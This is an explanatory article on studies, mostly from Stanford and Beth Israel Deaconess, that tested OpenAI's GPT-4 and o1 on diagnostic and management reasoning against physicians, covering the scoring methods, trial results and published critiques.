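# Studies of physicians using OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 for diagnostic reasoning

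## How diagnostic reasoning is tested, and what GPT-4 had shown by 2023

Diagnostic reasoning is how a physician works out what is wrong with a patient from symptoms, examination and test results. Since 2023 a group of researchers, many at Stanford University and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, have studied whether OpenAI's language models can do this as well as physicians, and whether physicians do it better when they can use one. Most of the physicians in these studies practise general medicine. Some are attendings, the US term for fully trained senior physicians, and others are residents, who are still in specialist training.

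The research centres on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions in ordinary language. OpenAI released it in March 2023 as the model behind the paid version of its chatbot, ChatGPT. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and o1 itself on 5 December 2024 (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*). Newer OpenAI models have replaced both. The journal version of the 2024 study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), includes a note that models such as o3 had supplanted o1-preview, and some of the same researchers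 have since moved on to GPT-5.4.

### From findings to a diagnosis

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman has had a headache over her right temple for three weeks. Her jaw aches when she chews, her scalp hurts when she combs her hair, and she has lost some weight. A blood test shows marked inflammation.

A physician who reads this draws up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The list might include giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of the arteries, often those at the temple), a jaw joint disorder, migraine and a lingering infection. The physician then weighs each condition against the findings. A jaw joint disorder would explain the pain on chewing but hardly the weight loss or the blood test result, and migraine seldom begins at 72. Giant cell arteritis fits all the findings, so the physician settles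 on it as the final diagnosis and chooses the next tests accordingly. These could be an ultrasound scan of the artery or a biopsy, in which a surgeon removes a small piece of the artery for a pathologist to examine.

Giant cell arteritis can blind a patient, so many physicians would start steroids before the biopsy result came back. This is an example of management reasoning, which means deciding what to test, treat or leave alone. Management questions may have several acceptable answers, and researchers generally test management reasoning separately from diagnostic reasoning.

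A physician may name the right disease for a poor reason, or reason carefully and still settle on the wrong one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, therefore scored every part of a grid that physicians filled in for each case. The grid included three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Many earlier studies scored only the list of diagnoses or the final answer.

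### Why researchers use written cases

The description of the woman with the headache is a vignette, a written patient case, usually edited by clinicians, that a test-taker reads and answers questions about. Researchers trace the use of vignettes for testing computers to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), a *Science* article on how symbolic logic, probability and value theory could help explain physicians' reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues credit the article with arguing that diagnostic programs should be judged on complex written cases, a standard that has lasted more than sixty years.

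Written cases are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Every test-taker gets the same words, the answer is known, no patient is at risk, and researchers can give the same test to a program written decades later. The drawback is that whoever wrote up the case has already done part of the diagnostic work, such as knowing to ask the woman about her jaw.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, measured some of this help. They divided 377 published cases into about eight events each and gave them to o3 one event at a time. After the first event, o3 listed the true diagnosis among its possibilities in 27% of cases, and by the fifth its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. They also removed normal findings that a physician would have had to think of checking, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Across models,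 this cut the accuracy of the top diagnosis by only about 2 to 3%. Including these findings therefore seems to help the models only a little, though the cases remained heavily edited in other ways.

### The conference cases and the Berner cases

The cases in that experiment came from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of two sets used repeatedly in this research. Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, introduced the conferences, and the journal has published them since 1923. Each starts from a real patient's history, examination and test results. An expert then reasons through a differential diagnosis in front of colleagues, and a pathologist's finding establishes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues assembled 7,102 of these conferences.

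The conferences exist to teach, and their editors favour rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. The cases are therefore hard, but they are a poor guide to how a program would handle routine complaints such as a sore throat. They are also published with their answers, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so a language model may have been trained on a case before being tested on it. Researchers usually check for this by comparing performance on cases published before and after the model's training data ends. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases, as did the researchers who tested o1-preview. These results make memorisation less likely as the main explanation for high scores, but they can't rule it out for any single case.

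The other set of cases comes from *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 summaries of difficult cases, based on actual patients. The researchers entered the findings into four commercial programs (DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR), using the vocabulary supplied by each program's developer. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable, but each also suggested about two more per case that the experts had not considered and judged relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, but they did not test whether physicians could do this.

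The custodians of these cases have never released them to the public, so that later test-takers could not have seen them. Thirty years later, this made the cases valuable for testing language models. Goh and colleagues chose six of the 105, looking for a broad range of illnesses and leaving out very simple and exceedingly rare cases. They modernised the laboratory reports and replaced phrases that would have given the answer away. For instance, "livedo reticularis" became a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. Because the cases are secret, outside readers see little of the material and can't easily judge how hard or dated it is.

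### Scoring a list of diagnoses

Marking a differential diagnosis only as right or wrong loses useful information, because a list that names a disease closely related to the true one may still lead a physician to the right test. *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) used a finer scale, now known as the Bond score, to compare four diagnostic programs on 20 test cases. Its abstract describes scores from 1 to 5, but the version in the GPT-4 and o1 studies runs from 0 to 5 and has no score of 1.

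| Bond score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

Suppose that a biopsy confirms giant cell arteritis in the invented patient, and that three test-takers had handed in these lists:

- *Migraine, jaw joint disorder, giant cell arteritis, sinusitis.* This scores 5. The actual diagnosis is there, and its third place costs nothing.
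- *Polyarteritis nodosa, jaw joint disorder, migraine, sinusitis.* Polyarteritis nodosa is a different inflammation of the arteries, and a physician who suspected it might well order a biopsy too. This would probably score 4, though a stricter rater could give it 3.
- *Migraine, tension headache, sinusitis, dental abscess.* This scores 0. A physician who went by this list might send the woman home untreated.

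Researchers often report the share of lists that score 4 or 5, which they label "exact or very close". By that measure, the polyarteritis list counts as a success, just like the list that had the right answer.

### GPT-4 on 70 conference cases

In June 2023, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, three physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess, published the group's first GPT-4 results in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*. They used seven conference cases from 2023 to develop a standard prompt, which explained the format and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability. They then took the 80 cases that the journal had published in 2021 and 2022 and excluded ten, four because they posed no diagnostic puzzle and six because they were too long for a single chat. For each of the remaining 70, they pasted in the text up to the point where the expert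 begins to respond, starting a new chat each time so nothing carried over. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the later cases were probably new to it, though the earlier ones may not have been.

GPT-4's top diagnosis was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39%), and its list included the correct diagnosis in 45 (64%). The lists averaged nine diagnoses, and when the correct one was included, its average rank was between second and third. The mean Bond score was 4.2. Brodeur and colleagues, who later used these results as a baseline for o1-preview, reported that 72.9% of GPT-4's lists included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. All three percentages describe the same 70 answers, so readers who see only one need to know what was counted as a success.

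One near miss shows how generous a 4 can be. The patient had an infection of the heart muscle with the bacterium *Listeria*. GPT-4 put Lyme carditis first, followed by nine other conditions, most of them inflammations or infections of the heart. The list scored 4 even though it did not include *Listeria*. Raters can reasonably disagree about such cases. The two main scorers gave the same score to 46 of the 70 lists (66%), and the third physician settled the rest. The two scorers' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when raters always agree, was 0.57, which counts as moderate.

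Seventy cases is also a small sample, which makes the result uncertain. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if they repeated the study many times. For 27 correct answers out of 70, the interval is roughly 27% to 50%. When the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

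Kanjee and colleagues thought GPT-4's 64% compared favourably with older diagnostic programs, two of which had found the diagnosis in 58% to 68% of conference cases in a 2022 study. They also compared GPT-4's mean Bond score of 4.2 with the 3.8 achieved by an earlier version of one such program. These historical comparisons are loose, because the programs faced different cases and the 2022 study marked answers only as useful or not. On the numbers alone, GPT-4 was roughly level with its predecessors. It had a clear practical advantage over the programs of 1994, because it could take the case as printed, without anyone translating the findings into a special vocabulary.

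Later tests of GPT-4 suggest that the 2023 figures should be treated with caution. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested it on 75 consecutive cases from the same hospital's series and reported that it ranked the right diagnosis first in only 22% of cases and in the top three in 42%. Differences in prompts and in the choice of cases may account for some of the gap. Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, gave 36 unpublished cases without laboratory results to GPT-4 and to DXplain, one of the four programs from 1994 and still in use. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 56% of cases and GPT-4 in 42%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

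Kanjee and colleagues tested no physicians. The 2022 study offers a hint of how physicians might have done. Two of its authors, doctors without special expertise in the diseases concerned, tried 50 of the conference cases and recognised only 28% of the diagnoses. Two people are too few for a reliable comparison, and even a larger group would not have shown whether physicians diagnose better with a chatbot, which is what matters most to a hospital thinking of giving one to its staff. The model achieved the 64% alone, answering a prompt that researchers had refined. A physician at work has to decide what to type, read the reply and choose whether to believe it, and may ignore a correct suggestion or abandon a sound first opinion for a wrong one.

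Google researchers tested this with their own medical model, AMIE. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to list possible diagnoses before and after getting help. The share of lists containing the correct diagnosis rose from 29% to 49% with AMIE, and clinicians who had AMIE did significantly better than those who had a search engine. The result is encouraging, but AMIE is a different model from GPT-4 and has its own interface. Testing whether GPT-4 helped physicians more than conventional resources, such as Google or the clinical reference work UpToDate, required a trial that gave it to some physicians and not to others. Goh and colleagues began such a trial on 29 November 2023.

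## The two GPT-4 trials, 2023 to 2025

Goh and colleagues ran their trial over one month and enrolled 50 US-licensed physicians, recruited through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia. Of these, 26 were attendings and 24 were residents. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and the median time in practice was three years. Only eight used ChatGPT every week, and 14 had used it once or not at all.

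A second trial, on management reasoning, opened a day later and ran until April 2024. The two trials used the same model and shared most of their researchers and much of their design. GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores in the first trial but raised them in the second.

### The diagnostic trial

The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to each arm, with the same mix of attendings and residents in each. Both arms could use conventional resources. One also had access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, while physicians in the other were told not to use language models. Nobody received training in writing prompts, because hospitals introducing chatbots at the time offered little or none. Each physician had one supervised hour to complete up to six of the unreleased vignettes and was told to put quality ahead of finishing. The physicians completed 244 cases, typically five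 each.

For every case, the physicians filled in the grid of candidate diagnoses, findings and next steps. This method, called structured reflection, comes from research on teaching physicians to check their own reasoning. The table shows the scores for part of an invented answer about the 72-year-old woman with the headache.

| Part of the grid | What the physician wrote | Points |
|---|---|---|
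| Candidate diagnosis | Giant cell arteritis | 1 of 1 |
| Findings for it | Pain on chewing, tender scalp, marked inflammation | 2 of 2 |
| Findings against it | Left blank | 0 of 2 |
| Most likely diagnosis | "Inflammation of an artery" | 1 of 2 |

The last answer loses a point because it is right but not specific enough. Graders marked the other two candidates the same way as the first, and also scored the next steps from 0 to 2. An implausible candidate earned no points, but the physician could still earn points for sound reasoning about it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later trial that reused the vignettes and the rubric, gives the maximum as 19 points per case.

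Two physicians graded each case independently, without knowing which arm it came from, and met to discuss it if their totals differed by more than 10%. Their weighted kappa was 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) after allowing for differences between physicians and between cases. *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial's preprint, gave the medians as 76.3% and 73.7%, or 14.5 and 14 points on a 19-point scale.

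Physicians with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) included 1, which means no difference. When the analysis distinguished incorrect, partly correct and fully correct answers, the odds ratio fell to 1.4 (0.7 to 2.8). The median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

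| Physicians | Change in score with GPT-4, in points (95% interval) | Change in time per case, in seconds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 (−4 to 8) | −82 (−195 to 31) |
| Attendings | 0.5 (−9 to 10) | −73 (−204 to 58) |
| Residents | 3 (−6 to 11) | −76 (−284 to 131) |
| Used ChatGPT less than monthly | −0.5 (−8 to 7) | −46 (−219 to 127) |
| Used ChatGPT more than monthly | 5 (−7 to 16) | −140 (−294 to 13) |

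The attendings' score interval in this table comes from the preprint. In the journal version it is given as −9 to 1, which appears to be missing a digit. The more experienced ChatGPT users had the largest estimated gains in both score and speed, as one would expect if skill with the chatbot mattered. But there were only 21 such users across both arms, and every interval in the table includes zero.

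### GPT-4 alone

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the six cases without a physician. They pasted in each vignette and its questions with a prompt they had refined beforehand, and ran each case three times in separate sessions. They then mixed the 18 answers with the physicians' for blinded grading. GPT-4's median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the conventional-resources arm (95% interval 2 to 30).

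Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4 was very good at diagnosis but that access to it barely helped physicians. Both conclusions need some qualification.

The trial had a better than 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 percentage points, or about one and a half points on the 19-point scale. It would probably have missed a gain of three or four percentage points. A 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, also interprets the interval as compatible with some benefit or some disadvantage. In the preprint, Goh and colleagues wrote that access to GPT-4 alone "may not improve" diagnostic reasoning in practice. The journal version changed this to "will not improve", a stronger claim than the data can support.

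GPT-4's 92% score was a secondary result, and the confidence interval around its lead is very wide. Running each case three times shows how consistent the model is, but the comparison still depends on six vignettes. Goh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as significantly better than both groups of physicians, though the main article reports a significance test only against the group that worked without it.

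The form of the cases also favoured the model, since the clinicians who wrote them up had already done part of the diagnostic work. In a Stanford news article, *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?*, Handler (2024) called the cases "structured and clean". Jason Hom, one of the researchers, contrasted them in the same article with admitting a patient at two in the morning, when a physician must piece together the story from the patient, relatives and the ambulance crew. GPT-4's score is good evidence that it could complete this kind of grid once someone else had gathered the facts. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the score as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

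### Was weak prompting to blame?

In the preprint, Goh and colleagues proposed that the researchers' prompt could explain why GPT-4 did better alone than in physicians' hands. A language model's answers depend heavily on how the user words the request, and the physicians had to work out the wording for themselves. Training them, or building a good prompt into the software, might therefore close the gap. This was a reasonable guess, but the trial could not test it because no group of physicians received either kind of help.

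It is also unclear whether the prompt included a worked example. According to the preprint, it was a few-shot prompt, meaning that it included the same example the physicians had received. The journal article describes it as zero-shot, meaning that it had no example.

In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) later tested part of the explanation. They interviewed 22 physicians who had worked through sample cases with GPT-4, and identified four approaches based on how much of the case the physicians gave the model: pasting in the whole vignette, pasting selected parts, writing a summary, or typing short queries as they would into a search engine. The researchers then classified the saved chats from both trials, covering 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases.

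The researchers expected physicians who supplied more of the case to score higher, since GPT-4 had received the full text when it worked alone. But no approach was associated with higher scores in either trial, including pasting in the whole case. Handler had reported that many participants treated GPT-4 like a search engine. The chats support this, but pasting in the whole case was also one of the two most common approaches.

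This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that physicians failed because they told the model too little, but it does not settle the matter. The physicians chose their own approach, and some may have pasted in the whole case because they were stuck, which would hide any benefit of doing so. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify the instructions that physicians gave along with the case, so better instructions might still have helped. They did not check the quality of GPT-4's replies either, so it is possible that GPT-4 often gave the right answer and physicians did not use it, a problem that prompt training would not fix.

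### The management trial

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a lung nodule to show that the best decision can differ between patients with the same condition. The nodule is 2 centimetres wide, in the upper part of the lung, and was found on a scan done for another reason. A physician should know that a nodule of this size and position is quite likely to be cancer, but that doesn't settle what to do next. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while one who dreads invasive procedures might have another kind of scan first. For a patient with a short life expectancy, repeating the scan from time to time may be enough.

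For the second trial, the researchers enrolled 92 physicians, 46 in each arm, from the same three institutions' email lists. About three-quarters were attendings, and the group was somewhat more experienced than the one in the diagnostic trial. As in that trial, the arms differed only in access to GPT-4, and the physicians had an hour. The five cases were rewritten from "Grey Matters", a series on the medical podcast Core IM about decisions with no clear right answer. Physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers after receiving new information.

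For each case, five experts wrote a scoring rubric: one member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. They reached agreement through a modified Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgements over several rounds. The published example concerns a 72-year-old who develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder removal. The rubric's 23 points cover the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for monitoring after discharge. Two sample answers earned 21 and 8 points.

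The experts gave points for every answer they thought reasonable, so nobody could be expected to earn every point. A score of 40% is not a pass or fail mark, and it cannot be compared with the scores in the 70s from the diagnostic trial.

Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those using conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), which would be hard to attribute to chance. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone, which answered each case five times, averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. Its estimated lead over physicians using conventional resources was 7.3 points, but this was not statistically significant (interval −0.7 to 15.4).

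### Longer answers and wrong answers

GPT-4 writes at length, and a rubric with many items favours longer answers. In an analysis added after the trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit from 6.5 to 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.7).

The adjusted figure may understate GPT-4's benefit. If GPT-4 reminded a physician to arrange a follow-up appointment, the answer became both longer and better, and adjusting for length would remove that real improvement along with any padding. The analysis can't separate the two, but it does show that over 40% of the measured gain was associated with longer answers and that some of the gain remained when length was held constant.

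Graders also took no points away for wrong answers, so a physician lost none by ordering an unnecessary scan or suggesting a harmful drug alongside the right one. allenlimd criticises this kind of scoring in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a 2026 critique of the o1 study, which used the same cases. He or she argues that it measures enumeration, because a model that lists everything collects most of the points and a physician who gives a short, focused plan can't. Goh and colleagues tried to limit the problem by capping the points for each question, and they note that some established clinical exams also don't penalise errors. The effect of length suggests that the caps did not remove the problem entirely.

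Ratings of potential harm might have shown whether GPT-4 led physicians to add bad ideas to good ones. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, rated every response without knowing which arm it came from. He judged 4.2% of responses in the GPT-4 arm highly likely to cause harm, against 2.9% in the other arm. He gave a medium likelihood to 8.5% in the GPT-4 arm and 11.4% in the other. The share that could lead to severe harm or death was 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they come from a single rater, and the trial was not designed to detect a difference in rare, serious errors.

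### Why the results might differ

The first possibility is that the two effects don't differ much. The diagnostic trial's interval of −4 to 8 overlaps heavily with the management trial's 2.7 to 10.2. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a difference of 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 12. The scales are not really comparable, so this is only a guide, but GPT-4 may have helped about equally in both trials, with only the larger trial being big enough to detect the effect.

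Extra time seems to explain little of the gain on the management cases. Physicians using GPT-4 did spend longer on these cases and, if anything, less time on the diagnostic ones, and Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model may have given them a useful pause for thought. But each extra minute was associated with only 0.6 more points, and the benefit was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. Testing the effect of a pause more directly would require a group of physicians told to stop and reconsider without a chatbot, which the trial did not include.

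The rubrics are a more plausible explanation for the difference between the two trials. The diagnostic grid had room for only three candidate diagnoses and three next steps, which limited how much a long list from GPT-4 could add. The management rubrics had more room for extra items, and the adjustment for length is direct evidence that longer answers accounted for part of the gain. The diagnostic trial reported no such adjustment, so the comparison is incomplete. Physicians still had room to improve on the diagnostic cases, since GPT-4 alone scored far above them.

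The management trial's results suggest that GPT-4 can help physicians with diagnosis as well as management. Some of the trial's questions asked for diagnostic decisions, such as listing what a newly found lung nodule might be. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher on these questions (95% interval 3.1 to 21.0), a larger estimated gain than on the management questions (6.1 points).

The kind of help GPT-4 gives may matter more than the subject. Adding a forgotten test to a plan may be easier for a physician than accepting a different diagnosis, which means admitting that the first one was wrong. This explanation would fit both trials, but neither tested it. The interviews by Siden and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Physicians generally disliked GPT-4's answers to the management case, found them too broad, and said they had relied more on their own experience.

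## The o1 study, 2024 to 2026

The GPT-4 trials tested physicians working with a model, but Brodeur and colleagues went back to testing the model alone in their study of o1. They gave o1-preview five sets of written cases, most of which physicians had already answered in earlier studies, and later tested o1 on the records of real emergency patients. The study can therefore show how well the models answer cases, but not whether physicians do better with them.

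### From the preprint to *Science*

The December 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, but in the abstract Brodeur and colleagues reported no improvement in estimating the probability of a disease or in listing possible diagnoses at triage, the first assessment after a patient arrives.

In June 2025 the researchers added the emergency-room experiment and submitted the paper to *Science*, which published it on 30 April 2026. The published title no longer included the word "superhuman", but Brodeur and colleagues still wrote in the new abstract that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". Their results don't quite support this, because the model's lead was not statistically significant on two measures.

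### Conference cases

The researchers gave o1-preview all 143 diagnostic conference cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2021 to September 2024. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Kanjee and colleagues had given 70 of these cases to GPT-4. On those 70, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 62 times (88.6%), compared with 51 times (72.9%) for GPT-4. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two models were equally good (p = 0.015).

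In one case the correct diagnosis was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which immune cells build up in the organs. GPT-4 listed nine other conditions and scored 0, while o1-preview listed the correct disease first.

Allen Li, who writes as allenlimd, objects that the Bond score gives full credit wherever the correct diagnosis appears in the list, and that the prompt didn't limit the list's length. On 101 cases that clinicians had answered in an earlier study, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 66.3% of the time, and one of its first ten was correct 81.2% of the time. Li attributes the difference to listing many diagnoses. But Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview also beat the clinicians when only the first diagnosis counted, and a longer list doesn't help with that. Length doesn't obviously explain its lead over GPT-4 either, since GPT-4's lists were longer in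 the three examples printed in the preprint.

The objection is stronger for the next part of the experiment, in which o1-preview proposed diagnostic tests. Two physicians judged its plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and helpful in another 11%. For a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed about 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and the plan was still rated helpful. Ordering that many tests in a hospital would cost money and could put the patient through painful, unnecessary procedures, but the scale included no penalty for this.

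Memorisation is harder to assess. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended in October 2023 and in 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop. Gustavo Carneiro, a machine-learning researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), thought memorisation unlikely but said that only a prospective study, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive, could avoid the problem.

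### Written reasoning and dangerous diagnoses

The next 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme that uses virtual patients. Each case has four stages: triage, questions about symptoms, physical examination and test results. At every stage, o1-preview had to summarise the problem, rank the possible diagnoses and justify them.

Two physicians marked these answers with the R-IDEA score, a 10-point scale for how well someone documents clinical reasoning. It covers the case summary, the differential diagnosis, and the explanations for the leading diagnosis and for the alternatives. o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of 80 answers. GPT-4 had done so on 47 of 80, attendings on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72.

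The earlier scores came from a 2024 research letter by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024), they gave GPT-4 the cases in August 2023 and compared its answers with those of 21 attendings and a group of residents. The R-IDEA score suits a language model well because physicians lose points if they consider an alternative but don't write down why it is less likely. Counting only perfect scores also treats a 9 the same as a 2. The result is good evidence that o1-preview explains itself more fully than physicians do, but it doesn't show that o1-preview is right more often.

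The researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, meaning conditions that could do serious harm if a physician overlooked them. Giant cell arteritis would be one for the invented woman with the headache. At triage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attendings or residents included. MDedge reported that GPT-4 had also performed much like physicians on this measure in Cabral's study. Only 18 cases had a cannot-miss diagnosis, so the study might not have detected a modest improvement.

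### The cases from the two GPT-4 trials

The researchers then gave o1-preview the five management cases and the six unreleased vignettes from the GPT-4 trials. The table shows median scores.

| Who answered | Management cases | Unreleased vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% | 74% |

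On the management cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 48.4 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% interval 38.3 to 58.5). Li calls the comparison between o1-preview's 89% and the physicians' 34% the study's most quoted result, but doubts that it shows better reasoning. In a sample rubric, one question about unexplained weight loss is worth 19 points across 22 items, and asking whether the patient can afford food earns as many points as ordering an abdominal scan.

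In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues conceded that o1-preview's wordiness might have raised its scores. They left this out of the limitations section of the journal article and reported no adjustment for length in either version. In the GPT-4 management trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 16,000 extra characters per case, or roughly 2,500 words, to gain 48 points. The rate may not hold for such long answers, but length seems unlikely to explain the whole lead, especially as GPT-4 is also wordy and earned only 42% on the same rubrics.

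Li's other objection is that this was a historical comparison. New graders marked o1-preview's answers without any physicians' answers alongside them, so they presumably knew that a model had written them. If they were more generous than the original graders, some of the gap would come from the marking. Re-marking a sample of the old answers could have tested this, but the article reports no such check. In the summary of the critique, allenlimd also states that the physicians had answered different cases. That is wrong for both sets in the table, which contain the same cases that the physicians answered, so easier cases can't explain the gap.

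On the unreleased vignettes, o1-preview's estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was 20.2 points, just short of statistical significance (95% interval −0.4 to 40.9; p = 0.055). That is a large gap, but six answers, one per case, are too few to measure it precisely. Li nonetheless cites the result as an example of the model's advantage being "small or absent" where a test measures focused judgement. The small number of answers also makes it hard to compare o1-preview with GPT-4, whose score of 92% left little room for improvement. The high score o1-preview achieved on unreleased cases is evidence against memorisation.

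### Estimating probabilities

The last set of written cases tested how well o1-preview could judge the chance that a patient had a disease, both before a test and after its result. In an earlier study, 553 practitioners, most of them physicians, had answered the same five primary care cases. An expert panel had worked out the correct ranges from published research. o1-preview answered each question 100 times. These are the median estimates after a positive test, for the four conditions tabulated in the preprint:

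| Condition | Correct range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

o1-preview did far better than the practitioners on breast cancer and the heart case. For pneumonia it made the same overestimate as everyone else, and for urinary tract infection it was further out than the practitioners were. A physician who trusted that 90% would treat many patients for an infection they didn't have. Brodeur and colleagues describe the model as similar to GPT-4 on this task, with a modest lead overall.

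### Real patients in the emergency room

In a commentary that *Science* published with the article, Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", a line that allenlimd quotes. Brodeur and colleagues concede that edited cases may overstate the models' ability. The emergency-room experiment partly answers the criticism because nobody had edited its cases for teaching. It worked as follows:

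1. The researchers took a random sample of patients who had come to the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess during a two-week period and had then gone to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covered 76 patients.
2. They copied text from each patient's record at three points. The triage text included age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note. The second batch added the emergency physician's notes, blood results and written reports of scans. The third came from the team that admitted the patient.
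3. Two attending internists, who specialise in general adult medicine, read the entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis.
4. o1, GPT-4o (another OpenAI model) and two other attending internists read the text from each point and listed possible diagnoses. The researchers kept no more than five from each list.
5. A separate language model put the lists into a common format and spelled out abbreviations, to hide who had written them. The internists who had settled the final diagnoses then gave each list a Bond score.

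The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 included an exact or very close diagnosis among its five for 51 of the 76 patients (67.1%), and the two physicians did so for 42 and 38. Li incorrectly describes the 67.1% as the share of cases in which o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list.

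This is the best-designed comparison in the study, because the physicians and the models faced the same patients under the same rules. However, the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and had to discuss the rest. They usually said they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a list, but one of them guessed for about 16% of lists and seems to have been right nearly every time. Those guesses covered too few lists to explain much of o1's lead.

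The lead was significant at the first two points but not at admission. Brodeur and colleagues stress the early advantage because physicians know least at triage, when the need for a correct decision is most urgent. Li stresses that the advantage fades as information accumulates, and adds that no treatment decision depends on the triage list alone. The lead may have narrowed simply because the admission notes contained the treating team's own assessment and plan, so every test-taker could read what other physicians thought was wrong with the patient.

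Several news outlets reported that AI had beaten emergency physicians. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (youcanknowthings, 2026) that the study had not tested any emergency physicians. The two doctors compared with the AI were internists, who rarely see patients at triage. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

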